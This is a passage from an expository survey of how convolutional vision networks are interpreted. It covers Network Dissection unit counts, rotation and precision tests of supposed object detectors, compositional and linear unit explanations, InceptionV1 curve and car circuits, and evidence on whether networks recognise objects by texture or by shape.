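*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) is a longer account of the same method. It sorts the scene-trained AlexNet's units by the kind of description people gave them. The last column counts the units for which raters accepted no description.

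| Layer | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 39 |
| 2 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 130 |
| 3 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 137 |
| 4 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 126 |
| 5 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 62 |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. The change is gradual, and even the last layer has 35 units that match colours and textures. Parts are rare throughout, which fits a network that has to recognise scenes by the objects in them.

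Other networks have the same order of layers but different numbers of detectors. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and AlexNet. The number of units explains part of this ranking, since VGG had the most unique detectors per unit. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. The closest matches were units for buses and airplanes in ResNet and DenseNet, with IoUs above 0.25.

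The training task affects which concepts appear. Bau and colleagues found many texture units but few object units in networks trained without human labels, for instance to reorder shuffled pieces of an image or to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because its input contained no colour. Training on captions, by contrast, produced many object detectors.

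When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768, the layer matched more concepts, but widening it to 2,048 added few. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised accuracy slightly but clearly reduced the number of detectors.

Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Some units changed what they matched during training, including two that first responded to roads and later became detectors, one for cars and the other for airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of 256 units kept their concept. Among the others, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. The old and new concepts often had a similar shape, texture or colour, so a unit may respond to a simpler pattern, with its label describing only what most often produces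 that pattern in the current images.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a revised method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, again trained on scenes. It replaced hand labels with those of a second network, which can label each pixel with any of 1,825 concepts. It also set the threshold at the top 1 per cent of activations, so its counts aren't directly comparable with those from 2017. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, where the number of parts peaked, the units matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of object classes therefore nearly doubled over the last two layers, while the number of parts fell only slightly.

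By contrast, in a network that generates pictures of kitchens, the layer that matched the most concepts had 41 units that matched parts and only 19 that matched whole objects.

### Would any direction do as well?

These counts suggest that single units are a natural place to look for concepts, but an earlier result had suggested the opposite. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in activation space, using AlexNet and a network that reads handwritten digits. For each unit and each direction, they looked at the images that gave the highest values. The images for a single unit seemed to belong together, for instance digits with a diagonal straight stroke, but so did the images for a random direction, such as digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies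 in the space of activations as a whole and that units have no special status in it.

If they were right, Network Dissection should find about as many concepts in random directions as in units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which replaces its units with an equal number of new directions at right angles to one another. In a layer with only two units, one for dogs and one for cars, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the directions (dog + car) / √2 and (car − dog) / √2. A dog photograph with unit activations of 4 and 0 has the values 2.8 and −2.8 in the new directions, and a car photograph with activations of 0 and 4 has the values 2.8 and 2.8. The first direction has the same value for both photographs, so it doesn't distinguish dogs from cars. The rotation loses no information, and the network could compensate for it in the next layer, as with the 768 numbers in a vision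 transformer.

When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the later layers of a network on rotated and on unrotated activity, and accuracy was 51.7 and 51.9 per cent respectively. The rotated layer was therefore about as useful for the task but much harder to label.

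The two studies probably disagree because Szegedy and colleagues judged only the top images, and by eye. Zhou and colleagues found one random combination of units whose top images looked like a very consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single head unit. Many directions have a few coherent top images, but far fewer match a concept across a large collection.

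The rotation test shows that units match nameable concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't compare units with directions chosen to fit a concept, which could match that concept better than any unit does.

### Hits and false alarms

A unit can match a concept better than a random direction does and still be bad at detecting it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested supposed object detectors by counting hits and false alarms, as one would for a medical test. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

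Of the 60 photographs that most strongly activated one unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold set at the top 60 misses 95 per cent of them. Seventy-two monarchs didn't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also lets in other things. Gale and colleagues calculated what share of its preferred class each unit ranked above every image from any other class. The highest share was 8 per cent, for a different monarch unit.

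They also looked for the threshold at which each unit best separated one class from the rest, giving equal weight to the share of that class above the threshold and the share of other images below it. Even then, for every unit, at least 96 per cent of the images above the threshold belonged to other classes.

That figure depends heavily on how rare each class is. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 of each class. Suppose a unit fires for 40 of the 50 photographs of one dog breed and for 2 per cent of the other 49,950, which is 999 photographs. Only 40 of the 1,039 photographs it fires for, or about 4 per cent, show that breed. Yet the unit is 40 times as likely to fire for a photograph of that breed as for any other photograph. If half of the photographs showed the breed and the unit fired at the same rates, about 98 per cent of the photographs it fired for would show the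 breed.

The same arithmetic explains how Bau and colleagues could reach a more favourable verdict in 2020. Their VGG-16 network had a unit for airplanes, which none of its training labels named, though they did include airfields and hangars. The unit's IoU was only 0.09, but it distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. If both accuracies were 85.6 per cent, only about 1 per cent of the ImageNet validation photographs that made the unit fire would come from the airplane classes. Balanced accuracy measures how well the unit's activation separates airplanes from other images, but whether anyone could rely on the unit alone depends on how often it is right when it fires.

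Rarity doesn't explain all of Gale and colleagues' results. They also tested units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, using 100,000 photographs, 300 of them from ImageNet's three bus classes. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the unit with the highest IoU for buses (0.15) had an average activation of 132 for buses and 16 for other images, but only 45 of the 100 photographs that activated it most were of buses. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had none in its top 100. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a street scene containing a bus may count as a false alarm, but that is unlikely to explain the GoogLeNet result.

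Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that a detector should fire for most images of a category, and most of the images it fires for should belong to that category. The units they tested fall well short of this standard. Many are selective for a concept, but a single unit rarely predicts that concept well.

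### What does an overlap of 0.04 mean?

Freiesleben criticises Network Dissection because Bau and colleagues never explain why an IoU of 0.04, their cut-off for a match, should be enough, and the best examples they show have an IoU of only about 0.3. If the active region and the concept are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that less than 8 per cent of the active region lies on the concept. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and they cover only about a quarter of Broden's concepts. Up to 37 ResNet units match "airplane", so that concept doesn't seem to be stored in a single unit.

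The scores are low partly because of how the method works, so they understate how specific some units are. The method counts a unit as active at only 0.5 per cent of all positions, so the unit can't closely match a common concept. If sky covered 10 per cent of all pixels, a unit that fired only on sky would cover at most a twentieth of it and couldn't score above 0.05. The coarse activation maps also make it hard to trace the outline of anything small.

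The cut-off of 0.04 is also well above chance. An active region of that size, scattered at random, would have an expected IoU of no more than about 0.005 with any concept. But Network Dissection picks the best match from more than a thousand concepts, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The rotated layer is a fairer comparison, and it still had a fifth as many unique detectors as the original. Some matches just above the cut-off are therefore probably no better than a random direction would produce.

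The poor coverage of concepts is weaker evidence against the units. Training need not produce a unit for every word in Broden, and Zhou and colleagues' correlation of 0.84 suggests that units appear for objects that help with the task. The many airplane units may also respond to different kinds or views of airplanes, as the six lamp units did to different lamps, rather than being poor copies of one another. But this explanation contradicts part of the original claim, because a unit for one kind of lamp misses most lamps, so "lamp" is the wrong name for it.

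Freiesleben's most important objection is that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses a unit. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested whether it does by removing units.

### Labels that combine several concepts

A more complex label might fit better when a single concept such as "lamp" is too broad for a unit, or one such as "bus" leaves out half of what activates it. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept Network Dissection's threshold and IoU score but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit, for example, matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

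In the earlier example, the concept covers 1,000 pixels, the active region covers 400 and they overlap on 200, so the IoU is 0.17. Each kind of addition can raise it. Suppose a second concept covers 200 other pixels, 150 of them active. Joining the two concepts with OR gives a region of 1,200 pixels, an overlap of 350 and a union of 1,250, so the IoU rises to 0.28. Suppose instead that 500 of the first concept's pixels are blue and the unit is inactive on all of them. Adding "AND NOT blue" halves the concept to 500 pixels and keeps the overlap at 200, so the union falls to 700 and the IoU rises to 0.29.

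There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a procedure called beam search. They started with single concepts, kept the ten best, extended each by one concept in every possible way, kept the ten best results, and repeated the process. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose by 68 per cent, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little.

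Some labels changed completely. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but bullrings are one example of what the unit responds to. A ten-concept formula that includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields, reaches an IoU of 0.17.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units with their formulas. They judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination and that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks arbitrary at first, but the unit responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. So a list of seemingly unrelated words doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic, since the objects they name may share a visual feature that the vocabulary lacks.

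An average of 0.099 is still low, and one possible reason was that beam search had missed better formulas. It may discard a concept early that would have worked well in a later combination, and it can't return to that concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced the first practical method guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. The method calculates the highest IoU that any extension of an unfinished formula could reach, and drops the formula if another is already guaranteed to do better.

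They compared the results with beam search in the last convolutional layer of three networks. Beam search missed the best formula for 9 per cent of units in a ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in a DenseNet. But among the ResNet units for which the two methods disagreed, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077, and in the other two networks it rose by 0.003 or less. Better searching therefore won't make the formulas match the units closely. The remaining causes of the poor match are the vocabulary, the labelled images, the logical form, the threshold, and whatever the units do that no combination of human concepts describes.

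In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) criticise the focus on high activations because a label that fits only the images that excite a unit most ignores most of what the unit does. They switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that excited a unit most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, the top tenth for 31 per cent and the top half for 77 per cent. A photograph near the top still matters more than an average one.

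Their alternative describes a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, which predicts an activation for every image:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the image shows the concept, taken from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. An algorithm chooses the concepts and weights that best predict the unit's activations on one set of images, and Oikarinen and Weng test them on another. For one unit, the largest weights were 2.78 for snowmobile and 2.60 for ski. If a photograph shows a ski with probability 0.9 and a snowmobile with probability 0.1, these two terms contribute 2.34 + 0.28 = 2.62. The full explanation also showed that the unit responds, more weakly, to dog-like animals, which methods based only on its top images had missed although they found the snow.

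For the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.12 with Network Dissection's labels, 0.19 with CLIP-Dissect's and 0.38 with the best linear explanations. The improvement was similar in vision transformers. In the feed-forward units of the last block of ViT-B/16, the correlation rose from 0.17 with CLIP-Dissect to 0.35 with linear explanations, and in a larger transformer it rose from 0.05 to 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation.

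Oikarinen and Weng also fed the predictions back into the ResNet-50 in place of the unit's real activations and measured how much the network's errors changed. On their scale, 1 means the predictions work as well as the unit's real activations, and 0 means they do no better than fixing the unit at its average activation. Network Dissection's labels scored 0.02, and the best linear explanations scored 0.07.

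## How does a network build a part or object detector from simpler features?

The labels and formulas in the previous section describe a unit by the images that activate it. Its incoming weights offer separate evidence. If a unit detects cars, its largest weights should come from units that detect car parts, such as wheels. But interpreting those weights requires knowing what the earlier units respond to, so the work has to start near the pixels and move up. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for parts of InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*. They call a group of units, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit.

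### From edges to eyes and fur

The same team sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by hand. Most first-layer units respond to edges or to contrasts between colours. The edge units usually come in pairs with opposite weights. For example, the 3×3 filter from the first section could be paired with a filter that has every sign reversed. For an edge with its bright side on the right, the two filters give 3 and −3, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. For the opposite edge, they give 0 and 3 after ReLU. Some second-layer units add the two outputs, so they get 3 either way and respond to a vertical edge whichever side is bright.

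Third-layer units combine edges at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of these units respond to lines, and others to corners or tiny curves. In the fourth layer, units for small circles and eyes combine small curves with an earlier, cruder circle unit. Another fourth-layer unit responds to the absence of colour. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour units, so any colour suppresses it.

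One of the surprising families consists of units that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. This contrast is a useful sign of an object's edge when the background is out of focus, and fifth-layer units combine it with changes in colour to detect boundaries. Other fifth-layer units detect fur that parts like the hair on a person's head by combining simpler fur units whose directions converge.

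The families are a working classification, and many units were examined for only a few minutes. Still, knowing how a unit fits into its layer can help correct its label. The best match in Network Dissection's vocabulary for one of these early units is "cat", but the unit seems to respond to left-pointing whiskers.

### The case for curve detectors

The team studied one family of ten fifth-layer units much more closely than the rest. Each unit seems to respond to curves of a particular orientation. The team expected the study to take a week, but it took months. Many researchers doubted that units track anything people can describe, but almost everyone accepts that some units detect edges, and curves are only a small step beyond edges.

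Activation maximisation suggests that one of these units detects curves rather than clocks, even though many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks. The images synthesised to maximise its activation show curves, even when an added term rewards variety, and everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation. The unit could still have a second, weaker response to something else.

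To check whether a curve-detecting unit also responds often to something else, a team member labelled more than 800 images from across the unit's range of activations, without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the expected orientation, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Images with activations around zero mostly contained straight lines or no curves. The most negative values, before ReLU, came from curves facing another way. These results make it unlikely that the unit often responds to anything else.

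The same labels also show that the unit is an incomplete detector. It fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly, and most images labelled as curves activate it barely or not at all. Labelling errors may explain part of this. If the labeller mislabels as curves 1 per cent of a million images that leave the unit inactive, that adds 10,000 supposed misses, which could easily outnumber the rare images that activate it strongly. When the team weighted images by how much they activated the unit, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They believe the rest comes largely from noise and from faint curves that the labeller missed. This explanation is the weakest part of their case, although they did find such curves in many of the images.

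Researchers used drawings to change one property of an image at a time. Simple drawn curves raised the unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference, so the unit doesn't depend on a texture or a particular kind of object. The unit responded less to angles than to curves, and rounding off an angle's corner strengthened the response. But tiny changes to a drawing could also change the activation a lot.

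The team also rotated photographs that excited one unit. As that unit's activation gradually fell, the activation of the unit for the next orientation rose, which shows that the units detect rotated versions of the same thing. Together the units span the full circle, with some gaps. Units that respond to two orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors among the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

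The remaining evidence comes from the weights. A long curve consists of shorter curves placed end to end, and the fourth layer has units for shorter curves. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each of these units to each curve detector in the fifth layer. When the two prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights trace the curve. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. So the detector adds evidence for the right curve at every point and subtracts evidence for the wrong one. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights that anything else makes the detectors fire, although they can't explain many of the small weights. The grids are also slightly simplified, because in this part of InceptionV1 each one combines two steps and leaves out the ReLU between them.

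Units in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors as expected. This makes it unlikely that the response to curves is accidental and unused by later layers.

As a final test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of artificial units over five layers, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The resulting curve detectors responded to drawn curves much as the real ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. Detectors built from a description that left out something essential would have failed this test. The artificial detectors work less well with varied colours and textures, so the description is good enough for clean curves but doesn't cover everything the real units do in photographs.

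### A dog's head and a car

ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues found that the network detects a dog's head using two mirror-image sets of units across three layers. One set responds to heads that face left and the other to heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. Units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. A later layer adds the two sets together, giving units that respond to a dog's head facing either way. This is more elaborate than checking for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the receptive field, which could also detect a dog's head. The network also has more direct connections that bypass the two sets.

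If this account is right, removing one side should make the network worse at recognizing animals that face that way. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that without the unit for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. The slides don't give the number of errors.

The car detector, unit 447 in a middle layer called mixed4c, is simpler. The three units in the previous layer with the largest weights to it (237, 373 and 491) respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. According to Olah and colleagues, the car detector responds to windows at the top of its grid of weights and wheels at the bottom.

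In an invented example of such an arrangement, the grid has three rows with one weight each, and the layer adds a constant of −8 before applying ReLU.

| Row | Weight for windows | Weight for wheels | Weight for car body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Bottom | −2 | +2 | 0 |

An upright car gives activations of 3 for windows in the top row, the body in the middle and wheels at the bottom. The weighted sum is 6 + 3 + 6 = 15, and the constant reduces it to 7. An upside-down car gives −6 + 3 − 6 = −9, so the unit outputs zero. If the weights for windows and wheels were +2 in every row, the unit would respond equally to both cars.

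The negative weights also lower the sum for office blocks. Windows in all three rows give 6 + 0 − 6 = 0, whereas without the negative weights they would give 6. A bicycle's wheels give 6, too little to overcome the constant of −8. But a weighted sum does not strictly require both parts. If large, clear wheels gave an activation of 5, the total would be 10 − 8 = 2, and the unit would fire without any windows. So even a sensibly built car detector can produce the kind of false alarms that Gale and colleagues counted.

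Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, tested whether a program could find the car circuit without anyone inspecting the units. They scored each earlier unit's contribution to a later one as Hamblin and colleagues did, averaged the scores over 100 photographs of cars, and kept the five units per layer with the strongest connections to one another. This recovered all four units of the car circuit and others that also responded to cars. The original circuit is therefore correct, but it is only part of how the network detects cars.

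Their method also exposed a weakness in choosing units by weight, since a large weight contributes nothing if its unit is inactive on the images in question. They retrained InceptionV1 on images that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and then blocked the signal from the units selected for one object. Blocking units with large weights had almost no effect on accuracy, similar to blocking random units, but blocking units with high scores had a large effect.

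Circuits for whole classes are also much bigger than four units. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed the least important connections in AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 classes. The median class needed 5 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score on a measure of how well the class's output unit performed.

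InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads its signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs.

### Why the early layers are the easiest

In his talk, Olah estimates that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. If "early vision" means the first 1,056 units, the team understood about 850 of those and about 2,150 units in the rest of the network, or roughly a quarter of the rest. These figures rest on the team's own judgement of which units it understood.

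Early units are easier to study than later ones. Only a few layers separate them from the pixels, so researchers can trace every connection back to the image. A few numbers specify a curve, so it is easy to draw thousands of test images, while varying a dog's head in the same way takes a 3D model. Polysemantic units make the later layers harder still to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them could represent 25 possible relationships. The curve detectors therefore show that some units have a clear meaning and can be traced back to simpler features, but because early units are easier to study, they are weak evidence of how many units are like this.

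### Do other networks develop the same features?

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and saw a few simple features recur in networks trained on scenes. They call this evidence anecdotal. They also warn that a strong correlation between units in two networks doesn't prove they detect the same thing, since a unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies would often fire together.

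In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for units shared across eight models. Three of the models generate images, and five analyse them, having learned from class labels, captions or images alone. The researchers ran 1,600 images from a generator through the other models and calculated how closely each unit in the generator correlated with each unit in another model, over all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches, and looked for units in the generator with a match in every model.

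This typically produced about 50 shared concepts, a small number for models with thousands of units each. For pictures of people holding a tench (a fish), the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt and the fish itself, but also outlines, shading and skin tone. Some pairs of units will always be each other's closest match, even if neither represents anything, so the method needs a comparison with untrained networks.

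Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, made that comparison and extended the search to vision transformers with 80 million to 5 billion weights. They used 50,000 generated images and a stricter rule, counting two units as a match only if each was the other's closest match. Untrained networks gave few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with size. In trained networks, the number of shared units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from 40,000 to 600,000 feed-forward units, a 15-fold increase. With a power of 0.6, the number of shared units would grow about fivefold (15^0.6 ≈ 5) over that range, so their share of all units would fall to about a third of its initial value.

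To explain this, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features than units and a limited capacity to give features their own units. They rank the features by how much each helps the network, and assume that this value falls with rank r as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. They also assume that the more cleanly a feature is represented, meaning the less it is mixed with others in its unit, the less the network gains from separating it further. The network then does best by giving the most capacity to the top features and none to those below a certain rank. In a larger network this cut-off moves down the list, but part of the added capacity goes to features that already have their own unit. The number of cleanly represented features therefore grows only as N^(1/β), where N is the number of units. A power of 0.6 corresponds to β ≈ 1.7. However, the model can fit any power between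 0 and 1 with some value of β, so the observed powers are a weak test of it.

The model also predicts that shared units should become cleaner as networks grow, while the rest remain mixed. To test this on OpenCLIP, a family of models similar to CLIP, Dravid and colleagues showed a language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 images that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether they had a single coherent feature in common. As network size increased, the proportion of units that passed rose among shared units and fell among the others. This test has the usual weakness of top images, but it applied equally to both groups. The largest models have more of the units that people can most easily interpret than small models do, but these units make up a smaller minority of the total.

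## Do networks recognise objects by texture, by parts or by overall shape?

The car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows above wheels, so at least some units are sensitive to how parts are arranged. But the network's label comes from a weighted sum of many units, each averaged over the image, and this sum can give the right label even if it ignores arrangement. Fur, an eye and a wet nose could each raise the score for "dog" just as much if the nose were above the eye. Network Dissection's texture labels and the part detectors show what evidence is available to a network, but not which evidence determines the label.

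For years, many researchers assumed that networks recognise objects by shape. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on ordinary photographs could explain people's judgements of shape on several sets of images where earlier models had mostly failed. Two years later, a test that set shape against texture suggested that networks rely more on texture.

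### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best known has the outline and features of a cat but the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71 per cent probability of being a tabby, but it gave the combined image a 64 per cent probability of being an Indian elephant.

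The images combine 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, with 48 pictures of textures. For animals, the texture was usually skin or fur. For manufactured things, it was often many identical objects, such as dozens of bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues kept a picture only if all four networks they tested recognised it.

They combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses the activations of a convolutional network. These activations show which features appear where in an image. To describe texture, the method multiplies the activations of each pair of channels at every position and adds up the products over the whole image. If one channel has activations of 2, 0 and 1 at three positions and another has 1, 3 and 0, the total is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. Shuffling the positions leaves the total unchanged, so it records which features occur together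 but not where. The algorithm adjusts an image until its activations roughly match the cat's at each position and its totals roughly match those of the elephant skin.

This gave 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 with a conflict. The score is

shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

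The shape preference score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose a network's answers match the shape in 150 images, the texture in 450 and neither in 600. Its shape preference is 150 / (150 + 450), or 25 per cent. A second network whose answers match the shape in 90 images, the texture in 10 and neither in 1,100 scores 90 per cent, although it recognised fewer shapes. The score compares shape answers only with texture answers, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises shapes.

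Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape preference was 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues asked another group to ignore shape and go by texture, that group still often chose the shape.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made the images without style transfer, by cutting object silhouettes out of the texture pictures. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. Part of the original result may therefore depend on style transfer. That method defines texture by the statistics of a convolutional network, so it may produce textures that such networks recognise unusually easily.

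Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference came from the networks' design or their training by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer gave any clue to the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape preference of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. It was also more accurate on images with most kinds of distortion, though not blur. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for the network trained on them. Training on both sets together and then on photographs alone brought accuracy to 76.7 per cent. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to favour shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this.

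### Adding up small patches

If texture is enough for ImageNet, a network that uses only small image patches should do well. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks and called them BagNets. They started from a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which cover a single position and don't widen the receptive field. This limited the receptive field in the last convolutional layer to a width of 9, 17 or 33 pixels, in photographs 224 pixels wide. A BagNet computes class scores for each patch separately and averages them over the image, without using the patches' positions.

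The version with 33-pixel patches ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.6 per cent of photographs. The 17-pixel version did so for 80.5 per cent, about the same as AlexNet, and a full ResNet-50 does so for 92.9 per cent.

Because the scores add up, we can see which patches produced a label. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and confused them with storks. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold it up for the camera. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a network, five loose wheels are stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

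BagNets show that ImageNet hardly requires layout, but ordinary networks could still use it. Brendel and Bethge tested this by covering patches of a photograph one at a time and then together. If covering the wheel lowers the bicycle score by 3 and covering the saddle lowers it by 2, then covering both must lower it by 5 in a network that only adds up local evidence. Any other drop would mean that the network processes the two parts in combination. In VGG-16, the sum of the separate drops was close to the combined drop once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The match was worse in deeper and more accurate networks, so they probably combine information over longer distances.

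Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs by generating new images that matched the originals on the channel totals used in style transfer. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, though many of the scrambled images are hard for people to recognise. They couldn't repeat the test with ResNets because the scrambling method doesn't work on them.

The BagNets' success depends on useful texture in the training images, and without it a network needs larger regions. When Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on the repainted photographs, the share of images with the correct class among the top five fell to 48.9 per cent with 33-pixel patches and 10.0 per cent with 9-pixel patches. The full ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent on the same task.

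A small patch can contain shape as well as texture. A beak or a fingertip, for example, still has a shape in a patch 33 pixels wide. BagNets therefore show that local evidence is enough to recognise objects, but not that texture alone is enough.

### Local and overall shape

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, separated the shape of small pieces of an outline from the shape of the whole. They first showed VGG-19 a set of 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of something else, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. The network's first choice matched the shape for five images and the texture for four. It gave the texture category a higher probability than the shape category for 23 images, and a lower one for the other 17. Those 17 included 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

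*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up by the same group, summarises this result by saying that the networks classified such images by texture. That claim is stronger than a split of 23 to 17 supports. For most of the images, neither cue produced the correct label, perhaps because objects without a background look so different from the training photographs.

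VGG-19 did worse when there was no useful texture. Its first choice was wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings. It did much better with solid black silhouettes, where the correct label was among its top five for 20 of 40, not far from the 40 per cent accuracy that Kubilius and colleagues had found. Since every silhouette is the same black, VGG-19 must have used something about the outline. Its mistakes suggested that it used features such as straight edges rather than the overall form. For example, it mistook a bear drawn with straight edges for a warplane, a stretcher or a couch, which also have straight edges.

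Baker and colleagues tested this idea on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they rearranged the pieces, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other they kept the overall shape but gave the outline small, saw-like teeth. The table gives the share of images recognised. An image counts as recognised by VGG-19 if the correct label is among its top five, and by people if they named it correctly after seeing it for one second.

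| Silhouette | VGG-19 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 of 6 | 97% (includes other silhouettes) |
| Pieces rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Saw-toothed outline | 0 of 6 | 92% |

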